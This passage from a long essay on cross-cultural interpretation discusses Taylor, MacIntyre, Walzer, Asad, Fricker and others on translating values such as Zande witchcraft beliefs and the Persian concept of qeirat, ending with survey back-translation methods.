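An interpreter need not choose between seeing magic as an attempt to control events and seeing it as an expression of what matters to people. Taylor suggests that in some societies these are parts of one activity that people have not yet separated. This fits the oracle better than Frazer's view or Winch's. When a man falls seriously ill, his relatives use oracles to find the witch so that they can persuade him to withdraw his influence. They are looking for the cause of the illness and also dealing with a neighbour's ill-will, and Evans-Pritchard doesn't report that they regard these as separate tasks. This reading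 is also consistent with Mounce's second chicken, because the relatives need to know that they have the right man.

However, Winch stressed that the Azande have a working distinction between technique and magic. If a potter's pot cracks and people find a pebble in the clay, they blame the potter's work, not witchcraft. So Taylor's claim can apply only to what happens within magic. His "not yet" is also questionable because it suggests that the Azande are at an early stage of a development that Europeans have completed.

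Taylor thinks that a good contrast must also change how the interpreter describes her own society. Before she met the Azande, an English researcher might have assumed that "Why did he fall ill?" and "Who wishes him harm?" were obviously different questions. Now she can see that her own society keeps them apart, and may notice that it doesn't always succeed. Mounce gives the example of married people who lose a wedding ring and catch themselves thinking that the marriage will go wrong. He also suggests that most people would find it very hard to stick a pin through the eye in a good drawing of their mother. If they did, and she then developed an eye disease, he thinks few could avoid feeling, at least for a moment, that the two were connected.

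The 1971 essay gives another reason to expect self-description to change. Taylor calls human beings self-interpreting animals because what people feel and do depends partly on how they understand it. Someone who accepts a clearer account of what she is doing will probably start to do it differently. English negotiators could change in this way if the contrast with the Japanese village made them see their independence from one another as one possible arrangement among others. In *Reconciliation and the Fusion of Horizons*, Tchir wants Canadians to use Taylor's idea in reconciliation between Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people, where a description that left one side's view of itself unchanged would be of little use.

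### Whether a contrast is only English enlarged

Taylor describes magic in terms of "control" and "expression." An obvious complaint is that these words come from European philosophy, and that no Zande would think of describing himself as someone who hadn't separated the two.

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz partly answered this question in "From the Native's Point of View" (1974) by distinguishing experience-near from experience-distant concepts. People use experience-near concepts, such as "love", without effort to describe what they and those around them feel and do. Specialists use experience-distant concepts, such as the psychoanalytic term "object cathexis", for their own purposes. Geertz thought that the difference is one of degree, and that an anthropologist needs both kinds in order to write about witchcraft neither as a witch would nor as a geometer would.

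On this view, the opposition between "theirs" and "ours" is too simple. "Second spear" is experience-near for the Azande, but an English farmer is as unlikely as a Zande farmer to say that he is "expressing an attitude to contingencies". So Taylor's vocabulary is not exactly everyday English. It isn't neutral either, because the specialists who use it learned it at European and American universities and chose its distinctions to answer European philosophers' questions.

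The interpreter might do better to borrow a concept from the Azande and apply it to both peoples. When a granary collapses and kills someone, the Azande look for a "second spear", a witch who helped cause the death, while English people accept that termites had eaten the supports. But when one Zande murders another with a knife, his people put him to death and don't look for a witch, because they already have someone to punish. English courts also want someone to answer for a murder, and Evans-Pritchard remarks that his own society treats scientific theories of causation as irrelevant when dealing with crime. Both peoples sometimes want a person to answer for a death as well as an explanation of how it happened, but they disagree about which deaths someone must answer for.

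That description is still in English, but Taylor can accept this, since the fusion of horizons also works by extending a language the interpreter already speaks. Not every extension changes how she describes her own society, though. An English speaker who learns the word "benge" can name one more thing the Azande use, but she describes England as before. If she learns to ask where the English look for a second spear, she has something new to say about inquests and murder trials. A contrast vocabulary should also let the Azande criticise the English, for example for leaving most deaths unanswered, because a vocabulary that could only show the Azande to be mistaken would still belong to the English.

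A vocabulary could pass both of these tests and still misrepresent the Azande. In the 1971 essay, Taylor says that a successful interpretation makes sense of what was confused or puzzling, but that an interpreter can only offer more interpretation to someone who doesn't "see" that it does. Winch had no first-hand experience of Zande life, as Sharrock points out, and relied on Evans-Pritchard's book for his facts. Only someone who knows both languages well enough to notice a mistranslation could judge whether "second spear" still means in an English sentence what it means to the Azande.

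## Learning a rival moral tradition from the inside

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), especially the chapter "Tradition and Translation", MacIntyre sets out a theory of how moralities compete. People who know two moral languages well enough to catch a mistranslation are central to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre grew up in and around London but learned Scots Gaelic from an aunt, and two conflicting systems of values shaped his own early life, one from a Gaelic culture of storytellers and the other from a modern "culture of theories".

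MacIntyre uses "tradition" to mean an argument about goods and standards that people carry on over generations in their practices and texts. Lutz (2019) explains in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* that people learn from their tradition both what is just and how to tell good reasons from bad ones. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can judge between traditions from a standpoint outside all of them.

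An Aristotelian and a follower of David Hume may disagree about whether it is right to get as rich as possible. The Aristotelian argues that wealth is the wrong thing to aim at, because practical wisdom includes knowing which ends are worth pursuing. But on MacIntyre's account of Hume, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1989) summarises it in *The New York Review of Books*, desires alone determine people's ends, without any help from reasoning. The Humean therefore doesn't accept that the Aristotelian has given him a reason.

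### Two names for one town

In a 1985 address, "Relativism, Power, and Philosophy", MacIntyre described someone who belongs fully to two linguistic communities (quoted in Chopra, 2016, *Alasdair MacIntyre On Relativism And The Immigrant*). This person speaks one language to the older people of the family and village, and another to outsiders who offer a different way of life. Economic and social circumstances may eventually force this person to choose between the two.

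*More about MacIntyre* (Corfield, 2006) discusses MacIntyre's example of a person in Ireland in 1700 who lives among both Irish speakers and English settlers. The Irish speakers call one place *Doire Columcille*, St Columba's oak grove, meaning a place that has kept its identity since it became the saint's in 546. The settlers call it Londonderry, which refers to a settlement the English made in the seventeenth century. Anyone who uses that name takes for granted that the settlement is legitimate and that English is a proper language to name it in. A speaker who uses either name therefore takes a side, even though a phrase book could list the two as equivalents.

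The two communities also disagree about land. A settler who fences a field may say he was free to make it his because it belonged to nobody. His Irish neighbour may agree that it belonged to nobody but conclude that the settler has seized it illegitimately, because common land can never become private property.

Someone who understands both positions and finds no neutral way to decide between them may well become a relativist. Chopra, himself a bilingual immigrant, admits that relativism attracts him for reasons beyond the quality of the arguments. MacIntyre thought relativism was one rational response to this situation, but that people could find a better one.

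### Learning a language as a child does

The person in MacIntyre's example grew up with both languages, but MacIntyre thought an outsider could reach a similar position. *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry* (Cooper, 2015) sets out his distinction between knowing a second language and having a "second first language". A traveller who wants a taxi to a hotel can manage by matching foreign sentences to ones in his own language, because his purposes determine how much he needs to understand. A child learning to speak has no earlier language to match sentences with, and an anthropologist who lives with a community and learns its language in the same way has, in MacIntyre's phrase, become a child again.

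She also learns what MacIntyre calls going on and going further, which is the ability to move from one use of a word to a very different one and then invent a third. Suppose a commentator in Tehran complains that the national football team played without qeirat. Someone who has learned the word only from the car crash and the unfaithful partner may wonder who insulted the players. A fluent speaker would understand the complaint at once, and might extend the word again by joking that the goalposts had shown more qeirat than the goalkeeper.

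A learner who can do this in both languages can discover what doesn't translate. She tries to say in English something she can already say in Persian, and finds that every version leaves something out or commits her to something she didn't mean. Davidson's argument was about wholly untranslatable languages, but MacIntyre's learner has evidence that particular sentences don't translate, because she understood them before she tried to translate them.

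Cooper thinks that MacIntyre and Davidson disagree less than most commentators suppose. When MacIntyre calls a sentence untranslatable, he means that speakers of the other language can't express it *yet*. A person who has mastered both traditions may invent ways to say in one what people could previously say only in the other, as MacIntyre thought Thomas Aquinas did for the philosophies of Aristotle and Augustine. Members of a healthy tradition also have a motive to attempt this, because they believe their views are true and so can't ignore a rival that seems to exclude those views, even if they don't yet have the words to state its position.

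### What modern English does to other people's beliefs

A present-day historian can explain both "Doire Columcille" and "Londonderry" in English without endorsing either. MacIntyre thought that this flexibility of modern languages, which may seem to solve the Irish speaker's problem, has a drawback. As Corfield explains, speakers of a modern international language share few beliefs and no canonical texts, so they can translate almost anything but lack the common ground to settle a serious disagreement.

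Corfield compares this with mathematics. He imagines a Chinese mathematician in 1600 who knows the classic *Nine Chapters* thoroughly and then learns Euclid's geometry from Jesuit missionaries. Mathematicians today could restate both in set theory and check each proof or calculation, but he could not use set theory to decide which kind of mathematics was worth pursuing.

An Irish speaker who used the oak grove's name in 1700 expected listeners to treat the place as sacred. When a historian writes that the Irish "regarded the site as sacred", readers learn only what the Irish believed, and they can accept this without asking whether anyone was entitled to build there.

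MacIntyre preferred languages between the two extremes, such as the Greek of classical Athens, the Latin of the twelfth to fourteenth centuries, and the English, French and German of the seventeenth and eighteenth. Their speakers had enough canonical texts to support rival views, but few enough to keep the debate focused. Nussbaum complains that MacIntyre dismisses English as rootless because people use it to translate to and from so many local languages, but doesn't criticise the Latin of the Church for the same reason.

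MacIntyre could reasonably answer that medieval scholars who wrote in Latin argued from a shared body of authoritative texts. But English-speaking judges and theologians do the same today. If shared texts make the difference, he should criticise particular groups of English speakers rather than the language. English is also less neutral than he suggests, since people in Northern Ireland still reveal something about their politics when they choose between "Derry" and "Londonderry".

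### How a tradition can fail by its own standards

MacIntyre rejected relativism because he thought people could discover, by their own standards, that a rival tradition was better. He first worked out the idea in a 1977 essay that starts with Hamlet, who returns to the Danish court and no longer knows how to interpret what people there are doing. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis, in which people doubt their way of judging things as well as their particular beliefs.

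In a crisis between traditions, the argument for changing sides goes roughly as follows.

1. Members of a tradition can't solve problems that they themselves consider important.
2. Some of them learn a rival tradition well enough to understand what it offers.
3. They find that the rival can solve these problems, and can also explain why their own tradition failed where it did.
4. Because the problems were theirs to begin with, they can recognise this as an achievement, and they have good reason to accept that the rival is better.

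The explanation in step 3 keeps the change from being a mere conversion. A person who joins another tradition because he likes its music, or fears its army, can't say what was wrong with his old beliefs. MacIntyre wanted a person who changes traditions to be able to tell a new story about his past that explains why he held his old beliefs and why they misled him.

Nussbaum illustrates the pattern with astronomy. Scientists who put the sun at the centre solved problems left unsolved by earth-centred astronomy, and they could still keep much of Aristotle's biology.

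A tradition can also recover without outside help. Lutz lists three requirements for this from the 1988 book. The tradition's members have to solve the problems, explain why their earlier views were open to this kind of failure, and show how both the solution and the explanation fit into the tradition's longer history. Without the third, it would be hard to say that the same tradition had survived.

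Outsiders can't decide for other people that their tradition is in crisis. The contradiction about inherited witchcraft did not trouble the Azande, so on MacIntyre's test, a European who resolves it for them has not yet given them a reason to abandon the oracle.

No victory is final either, since after a crisis people can claim at most to have the best account anyone has given so far. MacIntyre contrasts Hamlet with Jane Austen's Emma, who discovers that she has misjudged her friend's social position, adopts Mr Knightley's view and never wonders whether his view might also be wrong. He thought that philosophers had usually behaved like Emma.

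### Confucians and Aristotelians

In a 1991 essay, MacIntyre applied these ideas to early Confucian ethics. Since the 1980s, many English-speaking scholars had read Confucius as a virtue ethicist, someone who, like Aristotle, cares more about forming good character than about finding universal rules (Silius 2013, *Neo-Aristotelian Confucianism?*). MacIntyre doubted that anyone could state Confucian ethics adequately in Aristotelian terms.

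A passage from the *Analects*, the record of Confucius's teachings, shows how describing his values in English terms can go wrong. When a friend gave Confucius a gift, even a horse or a cart, he did not bow unless it was sacrificial meat. Calling this "courtesy" could mislead an English reader, because a courteous person would presumably show more gratitude for a horse than for a piece of meat. Slingerland (2001), in *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, explains that Confucius was responding to the meat's ritual value. To predict when he would bow, a reader has to know something about *li*, the ritual practice through which Confucians train their feelings and judgment.

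MacIntyre thought Confucians and Aristotelians could agree that they were discussing the same subject. They disagree when they describe it in more detail, because each side then uses concepts that leave the other side's concepts with no application. Someone could compare them in neutral terms, but only with a description as general as "People should try to become good," which would also fit far too many other theories.

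MacIntyre therefore held that an Aristotelian who wants to argue with Confucians should learn their language as a second first language, then write a history of Confucianism from a Confucian point of view, judging its successes and failures by Confucian standards. She should also present her own tradition in the way that makes it most vulnerable to defeat. If she rejects Confucianism before doing this, she hasn't refuted it. MacIntyre conceded in the essay that he had himself described the differences from an Aristotelian point of view.

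Several scholars of Chinese philosophy took the essay as a threat to their work. Yu Jiyuan called MacIntyre's position confused, and May Sim wrote *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle* (2009) in reply. Silius answers that these critics misread MacIntyre, who denied only that people can understand Confucianism by restating it in Aristotle's vocabulary. Bryan Van Norden tried instead to compare the two traditions using "thin" accounts that would favour neither, but Silius thinks these accounts are not fully neutral.

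Slingerland agrees that the two traditions value different things, but finds that they have similar views of how people acquire excellence. In both, a student trains in established practices until the right feelings come naturally. A master can then judge when to depart from the rules. The rites called for a hemp cap, for example, but Confucius accepted the new fashion for silk because it was frugal. When most people began to bow at the top of the stairs, he kept bowing before climbing them because he thought the change was arrogant. Slingerland proposes this pattern as the shared structure that MacIntyre failed to find.

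The similarity seems real, but Slingerland took his list of features mainly from MacIntyre's *After Virtue* and then looked for them in the *Analects*, so he was likely to notice what fitted. MacIntyre could also reply that the pattern is too general, since it also applies to learning the violin. The pattern doesn't tell an Aristotelian whether Confucius was right about the stairs, though it could give her a good place to start learning why he cared.

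Silius reports an objection from David Hall and Roger Ames. They argue that the Confucian moral vision depends little on theoretical claims, but MacIntyre insists on comparing theories because he wants to find out whose claims are true. If they are right, his test is already more Aristotelian than Confucian. A Confucian might judge a tradition by the people it produces and see no need to ask whether its theory has solved its problems.

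### Objections to MacIntyre's test

Many readers have suspected that MacIntyre's view leads to relativism. If every standard belongs to a tradition, so do the standards by which people judge that one tradition has defeated another. Peter Seipel defended MacIntyre against this charge in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* in 2015. MacIntyre stressed that members of a tradition claim that their beliefs are true, not merely that their community accepts them. In a crisis, they can discover by their own standards that they were wrong.

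Cooper finds the 1985 version of this reply insufficient, because it may be rational to move from one tradition to a second, and then to a third, without coming any closer to the truth. MacIntyre's test also gives neither side a reason to change when neither tradition is in crisis, for example if Confucians and Aristotelians both deal with their own problems to their own satisfaction. He can say that one of them may still be mistaken, which is enough to avoid relativism but is little help to an Irish speaker who has to decide which community to live in.

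Nussbaum argues that MacIntyre relies on at least one standard, logical consistency, that belongs to no particular tradition. MacIntyre could probably accept this, because consistency alone rarely settles a moral dispute.

Nussbaum's criticism of MacIntyre's main historical case is more damaging. MacIntyre argues that Aquinas improved on Augustine by adding ideas from Aristotle. But according to Nussbaum, MacIntyre never explains why an Aristotelian should accept Augustine's starting point, the doctrine of original sin. Aristotle thought that human beings are naturally drawn towards virtue, and he counted a lack of sexual desire as a defect. She thinks MacIntyre relies on the Church's authority to secure agreement, then justifies that authority by appealing to original sin. If she is right, his favoured tradition has not passed his own test, which requires the losing side to see why it lost,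 though the test itself might still be sound.

Nussbaum proposes starting with experiences that all humans share. Everyone knows they will die and at some time fears it, so people anywhere can discuss courage as the trait of responding well to that fear, even if they disagree about which responses are good. Her definition resembles Elstein and Hurka's definitions of thick concepts, which leave part of the evaluation open. MacIntyre would call her definition too bare to decide anything, and she admits it is hard to get from common experiences to common norms. But the definition at least gives Confucians and Aristotelians a shared question to start with.

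MacIntyre can also sound as though he thinks each person has only one tradition. The philosopher John Haldane asked how MacIntyre could tell where one tradition ends and another begins. Cooper says he thinks partly in the English he grew up with, partly in the Spanish he learned later and, less confidently, in ancient Greek. In *Roots of a project on method* (Love of All Wisdom, 2018), a comparative philosopher who had long thought it obvious that many traditions are incommensurable describes coming to suspect that the barriers between them are more porous than MacIntyre would like to admit.

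MacIntyre's problem came from people who live in two traditions at once, and he never said that traditions were closed to each other. However, mixed loyalties make his test harder to apply. An Iranian student who says that qeirat has nothing to do with gender may be drawing on Persian poetry, Islamic teaching and liberal ideas about equality all at the same time. It isn't clear which tradition's standards she should use to decide whether her view has failed.

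### What a bilingual can tell people who speak one language

Haldane also pointed out that MacIntyre writes informatively in English about supposedly untranslatable words. If he can explain the Irish place name to English readers, it is hard to see what they are missing.

In 1994, MacIntyre replied that each language has its own standards for a good translation, so a translation that satisfies speakers of one may be unacceptable to speakers of the other. An English reader might be content with "Londonderry, which the Irish call St Columba's oak grove". An Irish speaker could object that this phrase presents the settlers' name as the real one and his own as a nickname. The English reader can't detect the fault alone but can understand it once a bilingual speaker explains it.

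A bilingual can most easily explain why a particular translation is wrong, but she can also explain how the other community sees the matter. In a passage from his 1988 book, reproduced in Mars Hill Audio's *How the Enlightenment blinded us*, MacIntyre says that understanding another tradition means attempting "the kind of account which an adherent would give", in the best terms one has. If her language lacks the terms, she can try to extend it, as Aquinas did, but her readers will then have to learn new uses of their own words.

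She can't give English readers her ability to understand new uses of the word qeirat and make her own. Once she has explained the remark about the football team, they will understand it, and may even guess what it means to say that a newspaper has no qeirat. But when they meet a use she hasn't discussed, they can't tell whether it is a joke, a mistake or an ordinary extension of the word. They have to ask her again, and they can't check her answer without consulting someone else who knows Persian.

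Even a listener who understands her may be unable to act on what she says. Suppose she interprets for the Irish neighbour in a settlers' court that hears only claims of ownership. She can explain in English that he doesn't claim to own the field and thinks nobody can. The magistrate may understand her fully and still rule for the settler, because only the settler has made a claim the court recognises.

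## Who speaks for a community, and whose language gives way

When a bilingual woman explains in a settlers' court that her Irish neighbour thinks nobody can own the field, she speaks for one man. A historian who writes that "the Irish" thought so speaks for a great many people, including any who disagreed. The court also hears the case in English and under English rules, so the neighbour's idea has to fit the settlers' categories, which never have to change to fit his. Anyone who writes about "a culture's values" can easily overlook both the disagreement within a community and the unequal standing of the two languages.

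### Justice and shared meanings

Michael Walzer, whom critics counted among the communitarians, built a theory of justice on what members of a society share. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that people can't say who should get a good until they know what it means to those who make and use it. Bread may be food, the body of Christ or a means of hospitality, and if the gods demanded burnt offerings of bread, it isn't clear that feeding people would come first. Walzer thought that the right way to distribute a good follows from its meaning (Reiner, *Walzer and Justice*, 2025). If people understand medical care as something for the sick, the sick should get it, rich or not. On this view, a society is just if its members live by their shared understandings, so an accurate description of those understandings would settle most questions about what justice requires there.

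The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book in *The New York Review of Books*, doubted that societies have shared understandings of the kind Walzer needed. Americans pay taxes for medical research and for the care of the old and the poor, but they also let the rich buy much better treatment. Both facts are evidence of what medicine means to them. Dworkin added that if people disagree about a good's social meaning, it has no shared meaning. Walzer had written that where understandings are controversial, a just society must be "faithful to the disagreements", and Dworkin couldn't see what that would involve.

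In a letter published in *The New York Review of Books* in July 1983, Walzer distinguished disagreement within a tradition from disagreement between people of radically different traditions. He put the American argument about racial quotas in the first group, since both sides accepted that offices should go to people partly for their talent and performance. He thought their quarrel displayed a shared meaning, and that anyone trying to settle it should look for the principles underlying the community's own institutions, as Dworkin's ideal judge does in a hard legal case.

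Dworkin replied that this judge couldn't help Walzer. The record of how Americans distribute medicine fits several readings. They may leave it to the market, with some inconsistent exceptions. They may treat it as a need and fail to live up to this, or they may hold the more complicated principle that they follow in practice. Dworkin's judge would choose the reading closest to abstract justice, but Walzer couldn't, because he denied that justice was independent of a society's conventions.

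He also remarked that moral traditions "are not clubs" in which everyone holds a single membership card. People can share a tradition at an abstract level and disagree at a more concrete one. A researcher who says that one side understands the shared principle better is taking that side, not making a "neutral, anthropological judgment". In the case of *qeirat*, Iranians may agree that people should stand up for those they are bound to protect, yet disagree over whether this makes a brother responsible for his sister's conduct. A researcher can report both the agreement and the disagreement, but she joins the argument if she writes that one side has the true idea of qeirat.

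Mullenix (1984) similarly complained in *The Limits of Complex Equality* that Walzer took too little account of social diversity and had no clear method for resolving conflict. Reiner thinks critics overstate how much agreement Walzer assumed. Walzer argued for free medical care while Ronald Reagan was winning elections on promises to cut welfare, so he can hardly have thought that most Americans already agreed with him. He started from the value Americans put on health and long life, which he thought had mattered less to people when belief in an afterlife was more widespread. Few Americans would now choose Achilles' short and glorious life. This account of a shared value is plausible, but the value seems too general to decide between Walzer and his opponents, because someone can want to live to ninety and still think she should pay her own doctor.

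### Critics inside the community

If justice follows shared meanings, a critic might be able to appeal only to what everyone already accepts. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, Walzer (1985) argued that this usually gives critics plenty of grounds for criticism. His "connected critic" argues with fellow members on principles they recognise, as Gandhi did in India and Orwell in Britain.

He borrowed the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's explanation that a ruling group has to win over people who have ideas of their own, so it makes concessions to them in the principles it professes. When French revolutionaries spoke of equality, they meant mainly equality before the law and careers open to talent. Later radicals used broader meanings of the word against capitalism. Gramsci's comrade Ignazio Silone wrote that people become revolutionaries by taking seriously the principles their teachers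 taught them.

Suppose an Iranian woman tells her brother that if he had any qeirat, he would defend her right to choose her own husband. She may be doing what Gramsci described, taking a meaning that used to be secondary, the duty to guard what other people value, and making it the main one. An outsider with a dictionary may think she has misunderstood the word, and a researcher who recorded only how her father uses it would make her usage look like a mistake.

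Criticism can also come from outside. Walzer discussed the Spanish missionaries who condemned Aztec human sacrifice as "against nature". He thought the Aztecs probably didn't understand this argument, though it may have connected with the feelings of the victims. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria observed that most victims, such as children, died against their will. "The Aztecs valued sacrifice" is therefore truer of some Aztecs than of others. Walzer added that the Spaniards used their argument largely to justify conquest.

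In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer developed the idea of a minimal morality that strangers can share. He recalled watching people march in Prague on television in 1989, carrying signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once that they wanted officials to stop lying and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests. He felt he could have marched with them, though he might not have agreed with them about how to run a health service. Walzer called the shared part thin and each society's full morality thick. He applied "thick" to whole moralities and ways of arguing, whereas Williams had applied it to single concepts.

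He held that people grow up with a thick morality, rather than starting with the thin one and adding to it, and that they notice what theirs shares with other moralities mainly in a crisis. He also thought that even one person speaks with several moral voices. A researcher might hear the same Iranian man defend qeirat as a husband and doubt it as the father of a grown daughter.

### Cultures without sealed edges

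The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), criticised the view that cultures are integrated wholes, which she associated with anthropologists such as Ruth Benedict. An ethnographer has to decide whose statements to treat as authoritative before reporting what "they" believe. Moody-Adams concluded that it is much harder than relativists suppose to show that two cultures fundamentally disagree about morality, because people within each culture dispute what its view is. She also rejected the excuse that people in slaveholding societies could not have known better, because she thought many of them chose not to know.

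In *The Claims of Culture* (2002), the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib attacked three assumptions she found in debates about multicultural policy: that cultures are clearly separate wholes, that each belongs to one population, and that someone can describe a group's culture without controversy. In her view, a culture looks like a whole mainly to observers, who need coherence to explain or govern people, and local elites often help them. Members know their culture as a collection of stories, rituals and habits, which they argue about as they pass them on.

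If Moody-Adams and Benhabib are right, understanding a foreigner differs only in degree from understanding a neighbour, and Walzer's two kinds of disagreement are two ends of a scale. An English atheist who wants to know what her evangelical sister means by "sin" has to guess, accept correction, and ask which other Christians would disagree. She may never come to share the idea. A Tehran student who thinks qeirat has nothing to do with gender may find it easier to explain herself to a student in London than to her own grandfather.

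Differences of degree can still be very large. An English visitor to the Azande lacks the language, the taboos and years of watching people consult the oracle, and goodwill can't replace them. Languages also have clearer boundaries than cultures, since the student and her grandfather share Persian even when they disagree. But a researcher can't assume that people across a border agree with one another, or that they will be harder to understand than people at home.

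### When agreement comes from power

An interpreter who hears open disagreement at least knows that her description is incomplete. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more worried about agreement. In *On the Logic of the Social Sciences* (1967), he accepted much of what Gadamer had written about tradition, but objected that people also use language to justify domination. If masters and servants have both learned from their tradition that service is natural, they may sincerely agree that it is. Further dialogue between them won't expose the domination, because they will use the terms they inherited.

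Habermas therefore thought that a critic sometimes needs a theory of how power and economic life distort what people say. He took psychoanalysis as his model. A patient may be unable to explain his behaviour because he has repressed the reason for it, and the analyst uses a theory to help him see the reason. The final test is whether the patient recognises the explanation as true of himself.

Gadamer answered that interpretation already includes criticism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him on similar grounds, noting that people who take up a tradition have to change it to suit their own situation. Gadamer also distinguished authority from mere obedience. Real authority, he argued, depends on people acknowledging it, and without that there is only tyranny. This doesn't fully meet the objection, since Habermas could ask how the servants came to acknowledge their masters.

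Gadamer's better reply to the comparison with psychoanalysis was that a patient goes to an analyst for help, but nobody has asked the social critic to treat his fellow citizens. He compared someone who keeps "seeing through" the people he is talking to with a spoilsport in a game. The critic has prejudgments too, and his theory may contain some of them.

Gadamer seems right that a theory doesn't entitle a critic to overrule people about their own lives. Walzer similarly doubted Marxists who attribute "false consciousness" to workers. He wrote that workers can be wrong about income differences or their chances of promotion, but he could not see how they could be wrong about what equality is worth to them. Yet Habermas's suspicion is still reasonable, and an interviewer can often act on it without a theory of anyone's unconscious. She can ask a wife about qeirat when the husband is out of the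 room, and find out what happens to women who say they dislike it.

### Unequal languages

Some British anthropologists did not share Gadamer's misgivings and compared themselves to psychoanalysts. David Pocock, a pupil of Evans-Pritchard, wrote that the anthropologist learns a people's private language and translates it into a scientific one, and he thought the translation should be potentially acceptable to them "in some ideal situation". In *The Concept of Cultural Translation in British Social Anthropology*, Asad (1986) objected that if the anthropologist has the final say about what people mean, he becomes the real author of their meanings.

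Talal Asad, an anthropologist, took most of his evidence from an essay by Ernest Gellner. Berber tribesmen in Morocco said that God chose their saints. Gellner argued that the tribesmen made the choice themselves, without realizing it, by treating certain men as saints. Asad pointed out that a tribesman who came to accept this would think more like Gellner and would no longer be the believer Gellner had set out to translate. Gellner may well be right about how these men became saints, but explaining a belief is different from translating it. Asad thought that an anthropologist could not be translator and critic at the same time.

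Mary Douglas gave a more cautious defence of hidden meanings. She acknowledged that the Lele of Central Africa had never told her the metaphysical meaning of their pangolin cult. She had worked it out from patterns in their practices, and compared the Lele to speakers who can't state the grammar they use. Asad replied that grammatical patterns are rules that speakers know how to follow, not meanings to be translated.

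Asad explained the confidence of such translators partly by what he called the inequality of languages. Western countries have more wealth and power, and people elsewhere want knowledge that is available in Western languages. When speakers of a weaker language translate from English, they tend to reshape their own language to fit. His example was Arabic, whose vocabulary and even grammar changed as nineteenth-century writers translated from French and English. Translators into English feel much less pressure to change English. A translator who wants to stretch English needs readers and institutions that will tolerate the result, and Asad thought she could do little on her own to make them tolerate it.

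The people an ethnography describes usually can't contest it. Asad feared that for a society without writing, an ethnography might eventually become part of the historical record, and even return in translation to shape what people remember about themselves. He stressed that ethnography's influence is small compared with that of television, trade and armies. Nobody has to intend these effects. According to Bardawil (2023) in *Talal Asad*, Asad's later work treats empire as a convergence of forces that no agent controls and that together create "a new moral landscape".

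Research on qeirat has one advantage over Gellner's essay, because Razavi and his colleagues let cultural informants object to their wording. But the languages are still unequal. A psychologist in Tehran who wants readers abroad has to explain how qeirat differs from "honour", while an English psychologist who writes about honour can leave qeirat out. The researchers who revised their concept of honour did adapt their English slightly, but Persian speakers could not have made them do so.

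### Experiences without a shared word

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), described people who lack words for what happens to them, whereas Asad's tribesmen had words for what they believed. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor repeatedly made sexual advances to her, and she developed pains in her back and neck. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she couldn't describe what had happened, said she had left for personal reasons, and lost the claim. She later met other women who had been through the same thing, and together they settled on the name "sexual harassment".

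Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when a society fails to understand an important part of some people's experience because they have had too little say in forming its shared concepts. The whole community lacked the concept, but the lack harmed only some of its members. The professor lost nothing by it, since other people could go on treating his behaviour as flirting.

In 2011, Rebecca Mason objected that Wood and the other women were not as confused as Fricker suggests. They knew that something wrong had happened, and they worked out a name for it once they could talk to each other. Gaile Pohlhaus added in 2012 that powerful people sometimes refuse to learn concepts that others already have. On their view, a researcher who can't find a word in a community's public language should look for one in its members' private conversations before she decides that nobody has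 the idea. Fricker's account still seems right about Wood on the day she filled in the form, when she had no phrase that the claims office would understand.

These cases also weaken Walzer's argument against false consciousness. Wood knew how much the professor's behaviour mattered to her, but until she met the other women, she could not easily have told an interviewer what kind of wrong it was.

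### How far members' assent can settle the matter

When members of a community accept a description of their values as accurate, their agreement carries more weight for some parts of the description than for others. If nearly all Persian speakers say that qeirat is the right word for the passenger's anger after the car crash, an outsider has no higher authority to consult, because she is trying to describe their usage. She still has to ask speakers of different ages, classes and sexes, since they may use the word differently.

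Community members' agreement with a description is limited evidence of why people care about a value. Men who benefit from qeirat may readily agree that "Iranians admire qeirat because it shows love for one's family", and women may agree out of politeness because they would face consequences for saying anything else. If several of those women say in private that they mostly experience it as surveillance, the researcher should revise the description even if a majority would oppose the change. Objections can be self-serving too, so the researcher needs to consider what each person risks or gains by answering.

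Members of a community have the least authority on questions of cause and consequence. Whether qeirat makes women safer is a question of fact, and Iranians can be wrong about it, as Walzer's workers can be wrong about their wages. A researcher may contradict them if she has the evidence, but she should present her conclusion as her own finding, not as what they really mean by the word.

Even when people agree to a description carefully and willingly, their agreement depends on the concepts they have at the time. Wood herself supplied the description "personal reasons", and if an interviewer had read it back to her that week, she would probably have agreed with it. A year or two later, the interviewer would have had to write something else, because Wood had new concepts for describing what had happened.

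## How surveys test whether a value means the same in two countries

Survey researchers seldom check a description with the people it describes. Instead, they ask thousands of people in many countries the same questions and compare the numbers. Claims that one nation values independence more than another usually come from such comparisons, and they hold only if the questions meant the same thing in both places. Researchers have developed statistical tests that can detect when a question works differently in another country, but these tests apply only to the questions that somebody thought to ask.

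### How a questionnaire travels

Most values questionnaires start in one language, often English. In those by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which are among the most widely used, respondents read short descriptions of imaginary people and rate each one from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One of these people thinks it is important to have new ideas and be creative. Researchers turn the answers into numbers, average each respondent's answers to the items that belong to the same value, and then average those scores across the respondents in each country.

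Researchers first have to translate the items, and many check the result by back-translation. One bilingual translates the English into Persian, for example, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates the Persian back into English. The researchers then compare the two English versions. This catches blunders well but works less well for a word like *qeirat*. Suppose an English item says that a man should defend his honour, and the first translator writes "qeirat". The second has learned the same dictionary equivalent and writes "honour". The English versions match, so the researchers don't notice that the Iranians answered a different question. Richard Brislin, who set out the method in 1970, warned that translators may share conventions for words that are not equivalent. The European Social Survey instead has translators work separately and then agree on a version with a reviewer.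 Any survey that asks what is "morally" wrong also needs a word for "moral" in every language.

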